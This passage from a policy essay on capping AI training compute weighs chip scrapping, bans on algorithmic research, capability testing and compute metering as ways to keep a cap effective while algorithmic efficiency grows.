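The total would therefore have to fall too. That would be hard on customers at first, although serving them also takes fewer operations as efficiency improves. A regulator could lower the total about as fast as the number of operations needed to run existing services falls, and customers would lose little except access to more demanding models.

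Smaller allowances leave the chips in place, so a government that withdrew from the agreement and broke the locks would regain its full computing power at once. Dismantling chips removes that danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if countries also gave up the chip supply chain, one that wanted to resume might need a decade or more to rebuild it. They decided against this because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Keeping pace with g = 3 would also mean scrapping two-thirds of the remaining chips every year, so a country with a million would have about 111,000 after two years. A regulator that had overestimated g could restore allowances the next day but could not restore scrapped chips. Any chips that another country had hidden would also matter more as the declared stock shrank.

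### Restricting research on algorithms

Scher and colleagues would slow the growth of A by prohibiting research that makes general AI models more capable. They are concerned about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of progress at the historical rate. Another such jump could make a cap obsolete with little warning, and a different approach to AI might barely need specialized chips.

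In Scher and colleagues' plan, training runs above 10²² operations could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. They think governments could keep track of researchers because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

If the restrictions halved the annual growth factor from 3 to 1.5, a cap of 10²⁶ would need to fall only to 4.4 × 10²⁵ after two years, instead of 1.1 × 10²⁵. But they would also seriously reduce scientific freedom. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and accept that the ban might have to cover a broad range of AI research. *The Closing Window* adds that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, that states would be reluctant to open classified programs to inspectors, and that rules for human researchers would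 achieve far less once AI systems could do the research.

Forethought argues that the case for a ban is weaker if most gains depend on scale, because a firm cap on training would then hold back much of the progress by itself. A ban without a cap would also work badly, because the best methods would become easier to notice as training runs grew. Even a badly built transformer, for example, might now be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM. A government considering both measures should therefore start with the cap, and add research restrictions if efficiency under the cap kept rising quickly.

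### Testing what models can do

Regulators could also test models and review the budget whenever a model passed a set level of ability. Tests detect gains from any source, including better data, distillation and longer thinking, without anyone needing to know g. They would also detect a specialized model that used few operations, if its developer had to submit it.

But a test comes after training. If the model turns out to be dangerous, its developer already has it, and *The Closing Window* explains that no one can yet prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted. Benchmarks also miss important abilities, and it is hard to translate a score into a level of risk. Pilz and colleagues add that abilities can appear abruptly as performance improves, so the successor to a model that passes comfortably may not pass. The regulator would need to set the trigger for review well below the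 level it feared, and would then review many harmless models.

Tests would be more useful combined with metering. Ho blames much of the uncertainty about efficiency on missing data, since developers often do not disclose how much compute they used. A regulator that metered every training run and tested every resulting model would know both the compute and the score for each one. Each year it could measure how much the number of operations needed to reach a given score had fallen, and adjust the next year's cap to match. The correction would always be late, because it would be based on gains developers had already made, but after two or three years it would be much better than a guess between 1.6 and 60.
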